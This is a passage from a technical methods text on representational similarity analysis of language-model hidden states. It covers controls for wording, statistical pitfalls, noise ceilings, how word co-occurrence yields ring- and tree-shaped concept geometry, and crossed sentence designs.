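$$\hat\sigma^2=2\big(\hat\sigma^2_{\text{models}}+\hat\sigma^2_{\text{items}}\big)-\hat\sigma^2_{\text{both}}.$$

The first factor in their work was human or animal subjects, who are closer to a random sample than language models are. Several models from the same family don't count as independent subjects.

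For a corrected RSA, each bootstrap sample should include the regression on the surface matrix, so that the interval also reflects uncertainty in the control. The interval still does not account for what the control missed. In the example above, it would only become narrower around 0.32.

### Curved relations

Even a surface matrix that measures wording perfectly can leave effects of wording in the residuals if those effects aren't linear. Suppose wording distance is low, medium or high, each equally often. Hidden-state distance rises between low and medium wording distance and then stays flat, because two unrelated sentences are equally far apart in the hidden states whether they share one common word or none. The concept matrix follows the same curve. As before, the curve correlates at 0.8 with hidden-state distance and at 0.7 with the concept matrix, which are otherwise unrelated.

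The best straight line through the three levels correlates with the curve at 0.87. The same calculation as for an imperfect control then gives a partial correlation of 0.24. Using ranks doesn't solve the problem, because medium and high distances have different ranks even though the hidden-state distances at those two levels are equal on average. A line through the ranks therefore misses the bend too.

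Mathewson's language distances have a bend of this kind. When two languages belong to different families, their basic words are about as different as they can be, and the pronunciation measure hardly rises any further. These pairs make up 82% of the total, and among them the correlation with the encoder's distances is only 0.04. A researcher who used this measure as a control would have to fit a single line to both the informative pairs and this large flat group.

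In the three-level example, subtracting each level's average separately removes the whole wording effect. For a continuous surface matrix, the researcher can add squared terms, fit a smooth curve, or divide the pairs into bands of similar word overlap and compute the concept correlation within each band. When Cui and colleagues tried squared and higher terms in a vision network, the fit barely improved, so they kept the linear correction for simplicity. A flexible fit should also predict distances between new items, because a curve fitted to a few dozen items may reflect quirks of those particular items.

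Nguyen and Eisenstein (2016), in *A Kernel Independence Test for Geographical Language Variation*, recommend a more general test of dependence, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion. Like CKA, it compares tables of similarities. With suitable similarity functions and enough data, it can detect any form of dependence. A researcher could use it to check whether the residuals still depend on wording after the regression. It isn't a control by itself because it doesn't remove the dependence it detects.

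### The best of many analyses

A researcher who can choose among 32 layers, two pooling methods, three distance measures and four surface matrices can run the same analysis in 768 ways. Reporting only the best result exaggerates the correlation, even if every version of the analysis is reasonable.

Suppose the true partial correlation is zero at all 32 layers and each estimate has a standard error of 0.05. If the estimates were independent, the highest estimate would average about 0.10, and there would be an 81% chance that at least one layer was significant at the 5% level. Neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, which reduces this inflation but doesn't eliminate it.

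The choice of control can also inflate the corrected correlation. The weakest measure of surface similarity leaves the largest correlation after correction, and a researcher who tries several measures may come to prefer it for reasons that seem good. Nguyen and Eisenstein make a similar point about the weights that define which locations are neighbours. They write that searching for weights that give a low p-value invalidates the test, so researchers must fix the weights in advance.

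A researcher who wants to report the best layer can include the search for it in the permutation test. For each shuffle, the researcher applies the same shuffled labels to every layer and keeps only the highest correlation. Comparing the observed maximum with these shuffled maxima corrects for the number of layers and accounts for their similarity. The same method works for a search over distance measures and controls.

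This gives a valid p-value, but the best layer's correlation is still an overestimate. Cross-validation solves that by choosing the layer on some items and measuring the correlation on others. But dividing 60 items into two halves gives only 435 pairs for choosing and 435 for testing, and leaves out the 900 pairs with one item in each half. Schütt and colleagues therefore average over several random divisions, with two to five groups depending on the number of items.

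If a layer matches the concept matrix significantly and GloVe doesn't, that doesn't show the layer is better, because the difference between their scores can be due to chance. Westfall and Yarkoni examined this kind of inference for two predictors in the same regression and found error rates that peak at 50–65% in most cases. The researcher should bootstrap the difference between the two scores. The comparison is also unfair if the model's score is the best of 32 layers and GloVe has only one score.

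*Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) follows many of these recommendations. Cacioli tested whether models place an extra gap between 9 and 10, where numbers gain a digit. The study used the numbers 4 to 20 and six models: Llama-3-8B (base and instruction-tuned), Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini. One hypothesis matrix contained only the differences between the numbers' logarithms, and another added a fixed amount for pairs of a one-digit and a two-digit number. Cacioli preregistered the hypotheses, ran 10,000 shuffles per layer, corrected for the number of layers, and used two distance measures to report results for every layer designated as primary.

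The matrix with the gap fitted better at every primary layer of all six models, by an average of 0.023 to 0.087 depending on the model. The Mantel tests show that each matrix matches the hidden states, but they don't test the difference between the two matches. A result at 17 out of 17 layers is also weaker evidence than 17 independent results would be, because each layer builds on the one before.

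More convincing evidence comes from positions where numbers don't gain a digit. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen, adding a gap at 150 improved the fit by 0.012–0.042, whereas adding one at 100, where numbers do gain a digit, improved it by 0.162–0.319. If a curved relation or a flexible analysis had produced the effect, it should have appeared at 150 too. Researchers who control for wording can similarly test an invented concept matrix that has the same correlation with the surface matrix as the real one. If the invented matrix still correlates with the model's representations after the correction, the correction isn't working.

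### Noise in the hidden states

Noise in the hidden-state matrix usually makes a result look too weak, unlike the problems so far, which mostly make it look too strong. A model gives the same hidden state for the same input, but a word's vector depends on which sentences the researcher chose for it, so different sentences would give a somewhat different RDM.

To estimate this noise, the researcher can split each word's sentences in half, build an RDM from each half and correlate the two RDMs. If they correlate at 0.67, the RDM built from all the sentences has a reliability of roughly $2\times0.67/(1+0.67)$, or 0.80.

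Removing wording makes the remainder noisier, because it takes away reliable variance and leaves the noise. If $\rho_H$ is the reliability of the hidden-state matrix, the reliability of its residuals is

$$\rho_{\text{res}}=\frac{\rho_H-r_{HB}^2}{1-r_{HB}^2}.$$

In the main example, where $r_{HB}$ is 0.60, the correction lowers a reliability of 0.80 to 0.69. Even a perfect concept matrix could then reach a partial correlation of only $\sqrt{0.69}$, or 0.83, and without noise the observed 0.25 would be 0.31. At an early layer that correlates with wording at 0.85, the residuals have a reliability of 0.28, which limits the partial correlation to 0.53. Partial correlations could therefore rise with depth simply because the residuals become less noisy. Noise in the concept matrix, for instance from human ratings, lowers the scores further.

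Noise can also create structure. Random variation makes two vectors look farther apart than they are, and words with more varied contexts have more of it. Schütt and colleagues avoid this bias in brain data by multiplying differences from two independent measurements. For hidden states from two separate sets of sentences, the simplest version is

$$\hat d_{ij}=\big(h_i^{(1)}-h_j^{(1)}\big)\cdot\big(h_i^{(2)}-h_j^{(2)}\big).$$

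Noise that is unrelated between the two sets cancels on average, so two words with the same underlying vector have an expected distance of zero.

An RSA score can also be low because RSA compares distances. Quilodrán and colleagues simulated 100 items with two properties that correlated at 0.5, and the distance matrices correlated at only 0.17 on average. The result was the same when the properties correlated at −0.5, because distances don't include direction. A partial RSA correlation of 0.15 may therefore correspond to a fairly strong relationship between the items' properties.

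Even very different representations tend to have positively correlated RDMs, so Schütt and colleagues warn against treating a score significantly above zero as support for a particular hypothesis. They recommend comparing the score with those of competing models and with a noise ceiling, which estimates how well the true model would do on such data.

### Reporting checklist

- State the number of items as well as pairs, and whether items share a document, author or template.
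- Give the three raw correlations ($r_{HC}$, $r_{HB}$ and $r_{CB}$) for every layer, next to the partial correlation.
- Report the result with all surface matrices together, and the reliability below which wording would explain the whole score.
- Shuffle items, not pairs. If items come in groups, shuffle in blocks and say which ones.
- Give a confidence interval from resampling items, with copies of the same item left out. If the claim covers models in general, resample models too.
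- Check for a curved relation between wording and hidden-state distance, and repeat the analysis with a flexible control.
- List every layer, pooling method, distance measure and control tried. Choose among them in advance or on separate items, or include the search in the permutation test.
- Estimate the reliability of the hidden-state and concept matrices, and give the highest partial correlation that the noise allows.

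## When co-occurrence itself produces the conceptual structure

Controlling for wording can also remove the concept the researcher is looking for. People write about related things together, so the words for them co-occur, and a model can learn the relation from those co-occurrences. If this is why a model's vector for *January* is closer to *February* than to *July*, subtracting co-occurrence from the vectors also removes information about the order of the months. Counts of word pairs are enough to produce concepts arranged in rings, maps and trees.

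### What word vectors keep from a table of counts

Word2vec pulls together the vectors of words that occur near each other and pushes random pairs apart. With enough dimensions, the inner product of two words' vectors would match their pointwise mutual information (PMI). But word vectors have a few hundred dimensions for many thousands of words, so training can only approximate the PMI values.

Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, worked out which approximation it finds. They replaced word2vec's training objective with a simpler one that produced very similar vectors. Minimising the simpler objective means fitting the inner products to a normalised co-occurrence matrix,

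$$M^\star_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)},$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the probability that words $i$ and $j$ occur near each other and $P_i$ is the frequency of word $i$. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, give the exact relation to PMI, which is $M^\star_{ij}=2\tanh(\text{PMI}_{ij}/2)$. The two nearly agree for pairs that co-occur about as often as chance, and differ at the extremes.

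| Co-occurrence relative to chance | PMI | $M^\star$ |
|---|---|---|
| Never | −∞ | −2 |
| Half as often | −0.69 | −0.67 |
| As often | 0 | 0 |
| Twice as often | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 200 times as often | 5.30 | 1.98 |

The limits at −2 and 2 matter because PMI becomes very negative for word pairs that hardly ever co-occur, and without the limits, these pairs dominate a least-squares fit. Vectors from such a fit do considerably worse than word2vec on tasks such as completing analogies.

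An eigenvector of $M^\star$ is a list with one number per word that multiplication by $M^\star$ only rescales, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. The best fit with $d$ dimensions uses the eigenvectors with the $d$ largest eigenvalues. If $\phi_\mu(i)$ is the entry for word $i$ in eigenvector $\mu$ and $\lambda_\mu$ is the eigenvalue, the word's coordinates are

$$w_{i\mu}=\sqrt{\lambda_\mu}\;\phi_\mu(i),\qquad \mu=1,\dots,d.$$

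The model learns these directions one at a time, starting with the one that has the largest eigenvalue. In Wikipedia text, each of the top directions corresponded to a recognisable topic. Word vectors therefore keep the patterns shared by many words and lose the details of individual pairs.

### Four seasons in a ring

Suppose a corpus gives the four seasons these values of $M^\star$: 1 for a season with itself, 0.5 for neighbouring seasons and 0.2 for opposite ones. In the order winter, spring, summer, autumn, the matrix is

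$$M^\star=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5&0.2&0.5\\0.5&1&0.5&0.2\\0.2&0.5&1&0.5\\0.5&0.2&0.5&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

It has the following eigenvectors.

| Eigenvalue | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The first eigenvector gives every season the same coordinate, so it has no effect on distances. The two eigenvectors with eigenvalue 0.8 place winter at (0.63, 0), spring at (0, 0.63), summer at (−0.63, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.63). The seasons lie on a ring in calendar order, although the only input was a table of how often their names occur together.

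With all four dimensions, the squared distance is 1 between neighbouring seasons and 1.6 between opposite ones. A concept matrix that counts the steps between seasons has the values 1 and 2 for the same pairs, so the RSA score is 1. But the surface matrix, $1-M^\star$, has the values 0.5 and 0.8, so it correlates perfectly with both the squared distances and the concept matrix. The partial correlation is then 0 divided by 0, and no calendar structure is left to test because the co-occurrence matrix already contains all of it.

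### Months, years and states

Real calendar words behave much like this example. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, counted co-occurrences among the 25,000 most common words in 2.72 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They found that how often two months occurred together depended mainly on the time between them and hardly at all on which months they were. They call this translation symmetry. When a matrix has this symmetry on a closed cycle, its eigenvectors are waves around the cycle.

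The wave that repeats once a year comes in two versions, a sine and a cosine, which together make a ring. Waves that repeat more often bend the ring out of its plane. Co-occurrence falls off roughly exponentially with separation, and in that case the wave that repeats $n$ times has amplitude

$$a_n=\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2\pi^2n^2}},$$

where $\sigma$ measures how slowly co-occurrence falls off. The slowest waves are the largest, so a plot of the top two components shows a ring.

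Years don't wrap around, so the theory predicts an open, curved line instead. For places, it predicts that the top components vary slowly across the map. Karkada and colleagues found patterns resembling both predictions in the word vectors. They also found similar shapes in the hidden states of Gemma 2 2B for months, years and the 48 contiguous US states. In EmbeddingGemma, a 308-million-parameter text-embedding model, they found similar shapes for the US states.

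Slow waves also make coordinates easy for a linear probe to read out, because a few of them added together approximate a straight line across the map or the timeline. Doubling the number of components should roughly halve the squared error for dates, but the same reduction for places takes about four times as many components. Co-occurrence alone should therefore be enough to produce accurate probes like those Gurnee and Tegmark trained on places and dates.

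The match between theory and models is mostly visual, and it has exceptions. The line of years has kinks at the two world wars, whose years appear together in many Wikipedia articles. Gemma 2 2B splits years into digits, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 have similar hidden states. In the model's hidden states for US states, the largest component separated two-token names, such as *New York* and *West Virginia*, from the rest. Karkada and colleagues left this component out of their plots, but an RSA would have included it.

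The theory also applies strictly only to word vectors. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) makes a related argument for next-token prediction, the task on which large language models train, and finds that concepts emerge as principal components of the training data's statistics. But a ring in a language model could have more than one source. Any similarity measure that depends only on the time between months has waves as its eigenvectors, whether the model derived it from pair counts or from sentences stating that February follows January. The word vectors show that pair counts are sufficient to produce a ring, but language models may not rely on them.

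### Deleting the months' co-occurrences

If the ring came only from how often the months occur with one another, removing those co-occurrences should destroy it. The abstract of Karkada and colleagues' paper describes removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but in the experiment they instead set $P_{ij}=P_iP_j$ for every pair of months. This makes the entries of the matrix $M^\star$ zero for those pairs, as if the months occurred together exactly as often as expected by chance. They then computed 1,000-dimensional vectors for all 25,000 words.

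The months still formed a ring in the right order, and their inner products closely matched the original co-occurrences that the edit had removed. The analysis left out *May* when finding the main directions, because it is also a common verb. An earlier study by Chiang and colleagues (2020) deleted sentences from a corpus instead, and analogies such as king − queen + woman = man still worked.

The ring remains because the time of year affects how often many other words are used. *Ski* occurs more often with *December* than with *August*, and *beach* does the opposite. Two months that occur with similar words get similar vectors, even if the months never occur together.

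Karkada and colleagues express this with a hidden variable $t$, the time of year. Each seasonal word $i$ has a favourite time $t_i$, and its probability rises near that time:

$$P(i\mid t)=P(i)\,\big[1+g(t-t_i)\big],$$

where $g$ is largest at zero and averages zero over the year. If words occur independently of one another once the time of year is fixed, averaging over the year gives a PMI that depends only on $t_i-t_j$. The symmetry then no longer has to be assumed, because it follows from the seasons. The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves also grow with the number of seasonal words. Editing the months changes only 144 of the 625 million entries in the matrix, which is too few to disturb a pattern that runs through a large part of the vocabulary.

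Because the vectors have only 1,000 dimensions, the fit keeps the strong seasonal pattern and drops the edit as if it were noise. With as many dimensions as words, the vectors could reproduce the edited entries too.

To test this explanation, Karkada and colleagues built vectors from only the 12 months and ten strongly seasonal words, again with the month pairs set to zero. These vectors recovered the order of the months. Using the number words from *one* to *seventeen* instead didn't work. The seasonal words succeeded partly because they were chosen using the known order of the months and each word's similarity to the month vectors. But adding randomly chosen words also reduced the error, though more slowly.

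Two controls that are easy to confuse give opposite results here. In the edited matrix, the PMI between every pair of months is zero, so a surface matrix of direct PMI values would be constant and couldn't explain any of the ring. A surface matrix based on the words' vectors would explain all of it. A match that survives a control for direct co-occurrence can therefore still come entirely from co-occurrence with other words.

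### Trees of concepts

Many concept matrices describe categories instead of cycles. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) showed that analogies can arise when discrete attributes, such as gender, affect which words occur together. Nava and Wyart extended this approach to hierarchies, which run from general concepts such as *animal* to specific ones such as *owl*.

They assume that two words co-occur less the more steps separate them in the WordNet hierarchy. In Wikipedia, the average fell roughly exponentially with the number of steps $d$:

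$$M^\star\approx1.967\,e^{-1.235\,d}.$$

This gives 0.57 for a concept and its parent, 0.17 for two children of the same parent, and 0.05 for concepts three steps apart. These pairs co-occur 1.8, 1.18 and 1.05 times as often as expected by chance.

Suppose a tree divides *organism* into *plant* and *animal*, *plant* into *flower* and *tree*, and *animal* into *bird* and *fish*. Swapping the two branches at any fork leaves all the distances unchanged, so each eigenvector either gives one value to all the words on a level or contrasts the two sides of a single fork. Forks near the top involve more words and have larger eigenvalues. With the fitted formula, the largest eigenvalue is 3.47, for an eigenvector that gives all seven words the same sign. The eigenvector that contrasts plants with animals has the next largest, 2.71, followed by the two that contrast *flower* with *tree* and *bird*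 with *fish*, at 1.80 each. If the vectors have only a few dimensions, they will separate plants from animals but may not separate birds from fish.

To test this more widely, Nava and Wyart selected 11,735 WordNet concepts, each with a single suitable word. They sampled trees of 15 words in which every fork has two branches. Trees of this size existed under 21 root concepts, and they used up to 5,000 trees for each. For every tree, they compared the top $k$ eigenvectors predicted by the formula with those of the actual vectors:

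$$g(k)=\frac1k\,\lVert U_k^\top V_k\rVert_F^2,$$

where the columns of $U_k$ and $V_k$ are the two sets of eigenvectors. This equals 1 if both sets span the same directions and averages $k/15$ for random directions.

Word2vec-style vectors and the unembeddings of Gemma 2B both scored well above vectors with shuffled labels. Unembeddings are the vectors that the model uses to turn its final hidden state into a score for each token. Both also beat a stricter baseline that shuffled words only within their own tree. Another 144 roots had smaller trees of seven words, and most of these also scored above the stricter baseline.

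The results were much weaker in the middle layers of Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, though still above the baselines. This matters because RSA normally uses hidden states rather than unembeddings. Nava and Wyart tested one layer per model and used only the word itself, such as "Cat", as input, so a prompt about the word's meaning might produce a stronger match. For now, there is good evidence that co-occurrence can explain hierarchies in the unembeddings, but much less evidence that it explains those in the hidden states.

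The exponential decay also holds only on average. Individual word pairs vary around it, so a co-occurrence matrix for real words won't determine their WordNet distances as completely as the season matrix determines the calendar.

### Does hierarchy need a function?

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) explain the same hierarchies by how concepts function. They define a concept as a hidden variable that is determined by the context and affects the output. On their account, it should be possible to make a model's output more about animals without changing whether it is about mammals or birds.

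This requirement constrains the vectors. The model's log-odds of producing *dog* over *eagle* equal the inner product of its final hidden state with the difference between the two words' unembeddings. Adding an "animal" vector $\ell_{\text{animal}}$ to the hidden state changes these odds unless

$$\ell_{\text{animal}}\cdot(\gamma_{\text{dog}}-\gamma_{\text{eagle}})=0,$$

where $\gamma$ denotes an unembedding. So every animal word must have the same inner product with the animal vector. It follows that the animal vector is at right angles to the difference between the vectors for *mammal* and *bird*, and also to the difference between *mammal* and *animal*.

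Park and colleagues tested this in Gemma-2B with 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts from WordNet. They estimated each concept's vector from some of its words, then projected the remaining words onto it. Those projections were near the predicted value of 1, while the projections of random words were near 0. The pattern disappeared when they shuffled the unembeddings. They found much the same in LLaMA-3-8B.

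Nava and Wyart found that the right angles don't require this function. They built artificial vectors from the fitted formula alone, without a language model, and the difference between a child concept and its parent was again nearly at right angles to the parent. When they replaced the parents with random concepts, the angles moved well away from 90 degrees in both the artificial vectors and Gemma's.

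However, this test may not require co-occurrence either. An essay on LessWrong, *intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, reports the same right angles for categories made of random objects, and for an untrained set of unembeddings. Park and colleagues first whiten the unembeddings, a transformation that equalises the variance in all directions and makes most words' vectors nearly orthogonal. Suppose three arbitrary tokens have orthogonal vectors $a$, $b$ and $c$ of length 1. The vector for the made-up category containing them is their average, $p=(a+b+c)/3$, and

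$$(a-p)\cdot p=\tfrac13-\tfrac13=0.$$

The member $a$ therefore passes the test as a child of $p$. A fourth token outside the category fails it, with a cosine of −0.5, so real parents are easy to distinguish from random ones even when the categories are meaningless.

The right angles are thus weak evidence for both explanations. The match between eigenvectors is better evidence for the co-occurrence account, as shuffling the words within a tree weakens the match. But this evidence is limited in the same way as the ring of months, because any similarity that decays with distance in the tree produces the same order of splits. Both accounts could also be true, since training on co-occurrence could produce an arrangement that the model then uses in the way Park and colleagues describe. To show that the model uses it this way, researchers would have to change the hidden state and check whether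 only the intended concept changes in the output.

### Three causal diagrams

A partial correlation treats wording as an outside influence to remove. Whether this is appropriate depends on how meaning, text and the model are connected.

| Role of the surface measure | Diagram |
|---|---|
| Confounder | concept ← choice of items → shared words → hidden states |
| The only route | meaning → co-occurrence → hidden states |
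| One of two routes | meaning → co-occurrence → hidden states; meaning → other evidence in the text → hidden states |

The first diagram describes a questionnaire that uses one stock phrase in all items on the same concept. The phrase makes the items' hidden states similar even if the model doesn't represent the concept, so controlling for shared words removes a false match.

In the second case, people write about winter and skiing together because people ski in winter, and the model learned the connection from their writing. Controlling for co-occurrence removes the only source from which the model learned the concept.

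The correlations can be identical in the two cases. If the surface matrix correlates with the concept matrix at 0.6 and with the hidden states at 0.7, then under either diagram the RSA score is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 and the partial correlation is 0. The researcher therefore cannot determine from these three matrices alone whether the model lacks the concept or learned it from text.

If the model also learns the concept from evidence other than co-occurrence, the partial correlation reflects only that other evidence. Suppose the standardised effect on the hidden states is 0.6 for co-occurrence and 0.2 for the other evidence, with the concept and co-occurrence again correlated at 0.6. The raw RSA score is then 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.56, and the partial correlation is 0.23. The partial correlation measures how closely the model's distances follow the concept beyond what co-occurrence predicts, so it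 understates how closely they follow the concept overall.

GloVe isn't part of any of these routes, because the language model never used its vectors. Controlling for GloVe removes the co-occurrence route only to the extent that GloVe captures the statistics the model learned.

Controlling for a mediator such as co-occurrence can also create a correlation. Suppose grammatical role affects both co-occurrence and the hidden states but is unrelated to the concept, and the hidden states don't reflect the concept at all. Among pairs with equal co-occurrence, those with different meanings must have something else in common, such as their grammatical role. If the concept and grammatical role each have a standardized effect of 0.6 on co-occurrence, and grammatical role has an effect of 0.7 on the hidden states, the raw correlation between the concept and the hidden states is 0 but the partial correlation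 is −0.35. A negative partial correlation may therefore result from the control itself.

### Reading a fall to zero

Suppose an RSA score of 0.42 falls to zero after a control for wording. The conclusion that the model lacks the concept is most convincing when the model could hardly have learned anything about the concept from the surface feature being controlled. For example, six of the 13 original US states have two-token names, but only four of the other 35 contiguous states do. A concept matrix for "original state" would therefore match Gemma's hidden states to some degree because of the tokenizer. If the match disappeared after controlling for the number of tokens, we would have no reason to think the model's distances reflect knowledge of colonial history.

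Months are the clearest example of a concept learned from co-occurrence. Static vectors place them in a ring, so subtracting those vectors from the hidden states should remove most of that structure. But Karkada and colleagues cite studies in which language models use circular representations for calendar arithmetic, such as finding the month five months after November. A structure that the model uses to answer calendar questions is a reasonable candidate for a concept of the calendar, even if the model learned it from co-occurrence.

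The word *May* shows what the subtraction would leave. Its static vector lies off the ring because it mixes the month with the verb. In Gemma 2 2B, *May* stays out of place in every layer when the prompt contains only the name of the month. With the prompt "The month of the year is May", it moves towards its proper place over successive layers. Static vectors can't predict this movement, so it would remain after the control, while the ring formed by the other 11 months would mostly disappear. A researcher looking only at the residual would find the model's correction for one ambiguous word but miss the circular arrangement of the months.

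The third possibility is that the surface matrix is too similar to the concept matrix for the test to detect an additional effect. If the two correlate at 0.95, less than 10% of the variance in the concept matrix remains after the control. A real additional effect of 0.3 would then appear as a semipartial correlation of only 0.09, which is hard to distinguish from noise. If the concept matrix comes from human ratings with a reliability of 0.90, the remaining variance could all be rating error, because the surface matrix already accounts for 0.95², or 90%, of the total. A result of zero would therefore be inconclusive.

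This last case is the easiest to detect, because it depends only on the correlation between the surface and concept matrices, which the researcher can compute before running the model. The researcher can also add a concept effect of known size to simulated hidden states and check whether the analysis recovers it. If it doesn't, a result of zero from the real model isn't informative.

Separating the other two requires evidence from outside the three matrices. It helps to compare controls that differ in how much meaning they can capture. If the match disappears after controlling for shared tokens, wording is the likely explanation. If it survives that control and disappears only after controlling for static vectors, the model may well have learned the concept from co-occurrence.

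The most direct test would be to retrain a model on text without the relevant co-occurrences. The month experiment suggests that deleting sentences with two months wouldn't be enough, because *ski*, *beach* and many other words would still provide information about the seasons. A researcher would have to break the link between all of these words and the time of year, which would leave the model little from which to learn about seasons.

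## Test sentences that separate wording from concept

Researchers can rarely change a model's training text, but they can choose test sentences so that those with related meanings share no more wording than those with unrelated meanings. The concept and surface matrices are then nearly uncorrelated before any regression, so similar wording is unlikely to make the model's similarity matrix match the concept matrix.

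The partial-correlation formula shows why. The correction replaces the concept distances $c$ with $c-r_{CB}\,b$, which hardly differs from $c$ when $r_{CB}$ is near zero. If $r_{CB}$ is exactly zero, the formula reduces to

$$r_{HC\cdot B}=\frac{r_{HC}}{\sqrt{1-r_{HB}^2}},$$

and the semipartial correlation, with wording removed from the concept only, equals the raw score. In the main example of the section on partial correlation, the surface and concept matrices correlated at 0.55 and wording alone predicted a score of 0.33. If they correlated at 0.05, it would predict 0.03. The control is still useful, because differences in wording add variation to the hidden-state distances that has nothing to do with the concept, and removing it makes a real match easier to detect.

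Well-chosen test sentences also protect against a poor surface measure. In the earlier example of a layer with no conceptual structure, the true surface similarity correlated with the concept matrix at 0.7, and an imperfect control left a spurious partial correlation of 0.32. If better sentences lowered the 0.7 to 0.05, the same control would leave a spurious partial correlation of only 0.02.

Selecting test sentences to separate wording from concept works only if the concept is unrelated to wording in general, not just to one measure of it. A researcher can resample sentences until word overlap barely correlates with the concept, as Groen and colleagues did with pictures, but the use of synonyms may still correlate with the concept. It is therefore worth checking the final set against a surface-similarity matrix that was not used to select it.

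### Crossing words with meanings

Paraphrases with few shared words are close in meaning but not in wording, and role reversals are the opposite. The triplet tests used both, and an RSA can too. Take three of the earlier example sentences and add a fourth, E:

- A: The dog chased the cat.
- B: The cat chased the dog.
- C: The hound pursued the kitten.
- E: The kitten pursued the hound.

Each of the two sets of words now appears with each of the two events.

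| Pairs | Word overlap (1 − Jaccard) | Concept: same event |
|---|---|---|
| A–B, C–E | 0 | 1 |
| A–C, B–E | 6/7 | 0 |
| A–E, B–C | 6/7 | 1 |

The two matrices correlate at −0.5, not 0, because no two different sentences share both their words and their event. The correlation weakens as the design grows, and is $-1/k$ when $k$ sets of words are crossed with $k$ meanings, with one sentence per combination. For ten of each, it is −0.1.

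Leaving out the pairs that share all their words removes the correlation. The remaining four pairs all have the same word overlap and the same distance between averaged static vectors, because A and B have the same average, as do C and E. A model that places A closer to C than to E must therefore have used word order.

However, a model could match the event matrix without encoding who chased whom. The dog comes first in both A and C, so encoding which animal the sentence mentions first would be enough. Adding passive sentences such as "The cat was chased by the dog" distinguishes between these two possibilities.

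### Subjects and antecedents in BERT

In *Picking BERT's Brain*, Lepori and McCoy (2020) used this kind of design to test whether BERT's vector for a verb reflects the verb's subject. They generated about 1,860 sentences such as "The doctors by the cars are ugly." Any noun could fill either position, so "The cars by the doctors are ugly" also occurred. Both nouns in a sentence were singular or both were plural, so the verb's number could not reveal which noun was the subject.

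One study compared BERT's last-layer vectors for *is* and *are* with three hypotheses. Each hypothesis joined the verb's GloVe vector to that of one of three nouns: the subject, the other noun in the sentence, or a random noun from outside it. These static vectors define the concept matrix, but they can't explain the result on their own, because the static vector of *are* is the same whatever its subject.

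A second experiment tested pronouns. In "The person believes that the politician loves himself," *himself* refers to the politician. Changing *himself* to *him* lets the pronoun refer to the person, so the correct noun is the second one for *himself* and the first for *him*.

| Sentences | Correct noun | Other noun in the sentence | Noun from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb, after a prepositional phrase | 0.524 | 0.478 | 0.440 |
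| Verb, after a relative clause | 0.667 | 0.651 | 0.600 |
| Pronoun *himself* and similar | 0.717 | 0.696 | 0.663 |
| Pronoun *him* and similar | 0.726 | 0.715 | 0.691 |

These are Spearman correlations. Even the irrelevant noun scores highly because every hypothesis contains the verb or pronoun itself, so only the differences within a row matter. The correct noun always scores highest, but it beats the other noun by only 0.011 to 0.046.

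The verb experiment rules out the explanation that BERT encodes the nearest noun, because the subject is farther from the verb than the other noun. But the subject is always the first noun, so BERT could instead be encoding whichever noun comes first. The pronoun experiment tests this by reversing the positions, and the correct noun still scores higher.

Lepori and McCoy report p < 0.001 for each of these differences. They drew 100 samples of 200 sentences from each set and applied a sign test to the 100 resulting differences. Each sentence appeared in about 11 samples, so the samples weren't independent and the p-values overstate the evidence. The test shows that the difference is stable within these sentences, but not that it would hold for other nouns and verbs.

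RSA had an advantage over a simple classifier here. Lepori and McCoy also trained a logistic regression to predict whether a word was the subject from BERT's verb vector and the word's GloVe vector. It did no better than always predicting the most common answer. A likely reason is that it adds up evidence from the two vectors separately and can't detect whether they match.

### One word in two grammatical classes

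A crossed design can also use natural text. For example, *walk* occurs as both a noun and a verb, so a researcher can compare the two uses without changing the word. *Everyone Was Right* made this kind of comparison with 78 word forms that occur as both nouns and verbs, and 49 nouns that occur as both subjects and objects. Every form appeared at least ten times in each class, in a collection of 41,095 annotated English sentences.

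Let $M[i,c]$ be the average hidden state of word $i$ in class $c$. The study split it into four parts:

$$M[i,c]=\mu+\alpha(i)+\beta(c)+\gamma(i,c).$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha(i)$ is what *walk* has in common across its uses, and $\beta(c)$ is what verbs have in common. The interaction $\gamma(i,c)$ is whatever is specific to *walk* as a verb. With two classes, it has a simple form. If $d_i$ is the difference between a word's average noun vector and its average verb vector, and $\bar d$ is the mean of these differences over all words, then

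$$\gamma(i,\text{noun})=\tfrac12\,(d_i-\bar d),\qquad \gamma(i,\text{verb})=-\tfrac12\,(d_i-\bar d).$$

To produce an interaction, a model has to change different words in different ways. A fixed vector per word is the same for both uses, so every $d_i$ is zero and there is no interaction. There is also no interaction if the model adds the same "noun" or "verb" vector to every word, because every $d_i$ then equals $\bar d$.

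The study tested three OPT models trained on BabyLM, a small corpus of the kind of language children encounter, and three Pythia models. The six models had 125 million to 1.4 billion parameters. At layer 0, the interaction made up less than 1% of the structure. It grew with depth to between 0.05 and 0.24 at the last layer.

| Share of structure at the last layer | Noun or verb | Subject or object |
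|---|---|---|
| Word | 0.66–0.85 | 0.83–0.90 |
| Class | 0.05–0.10 | 0.04–0.08 |
| Interaction | 0.10–0.24 | 0.05–0.09 |

These shares describe the averages $M[i,c]$. The interaction accounts for only 2–8% of the total variation between individual tokens, and most of the rest depends on the particular sentence.

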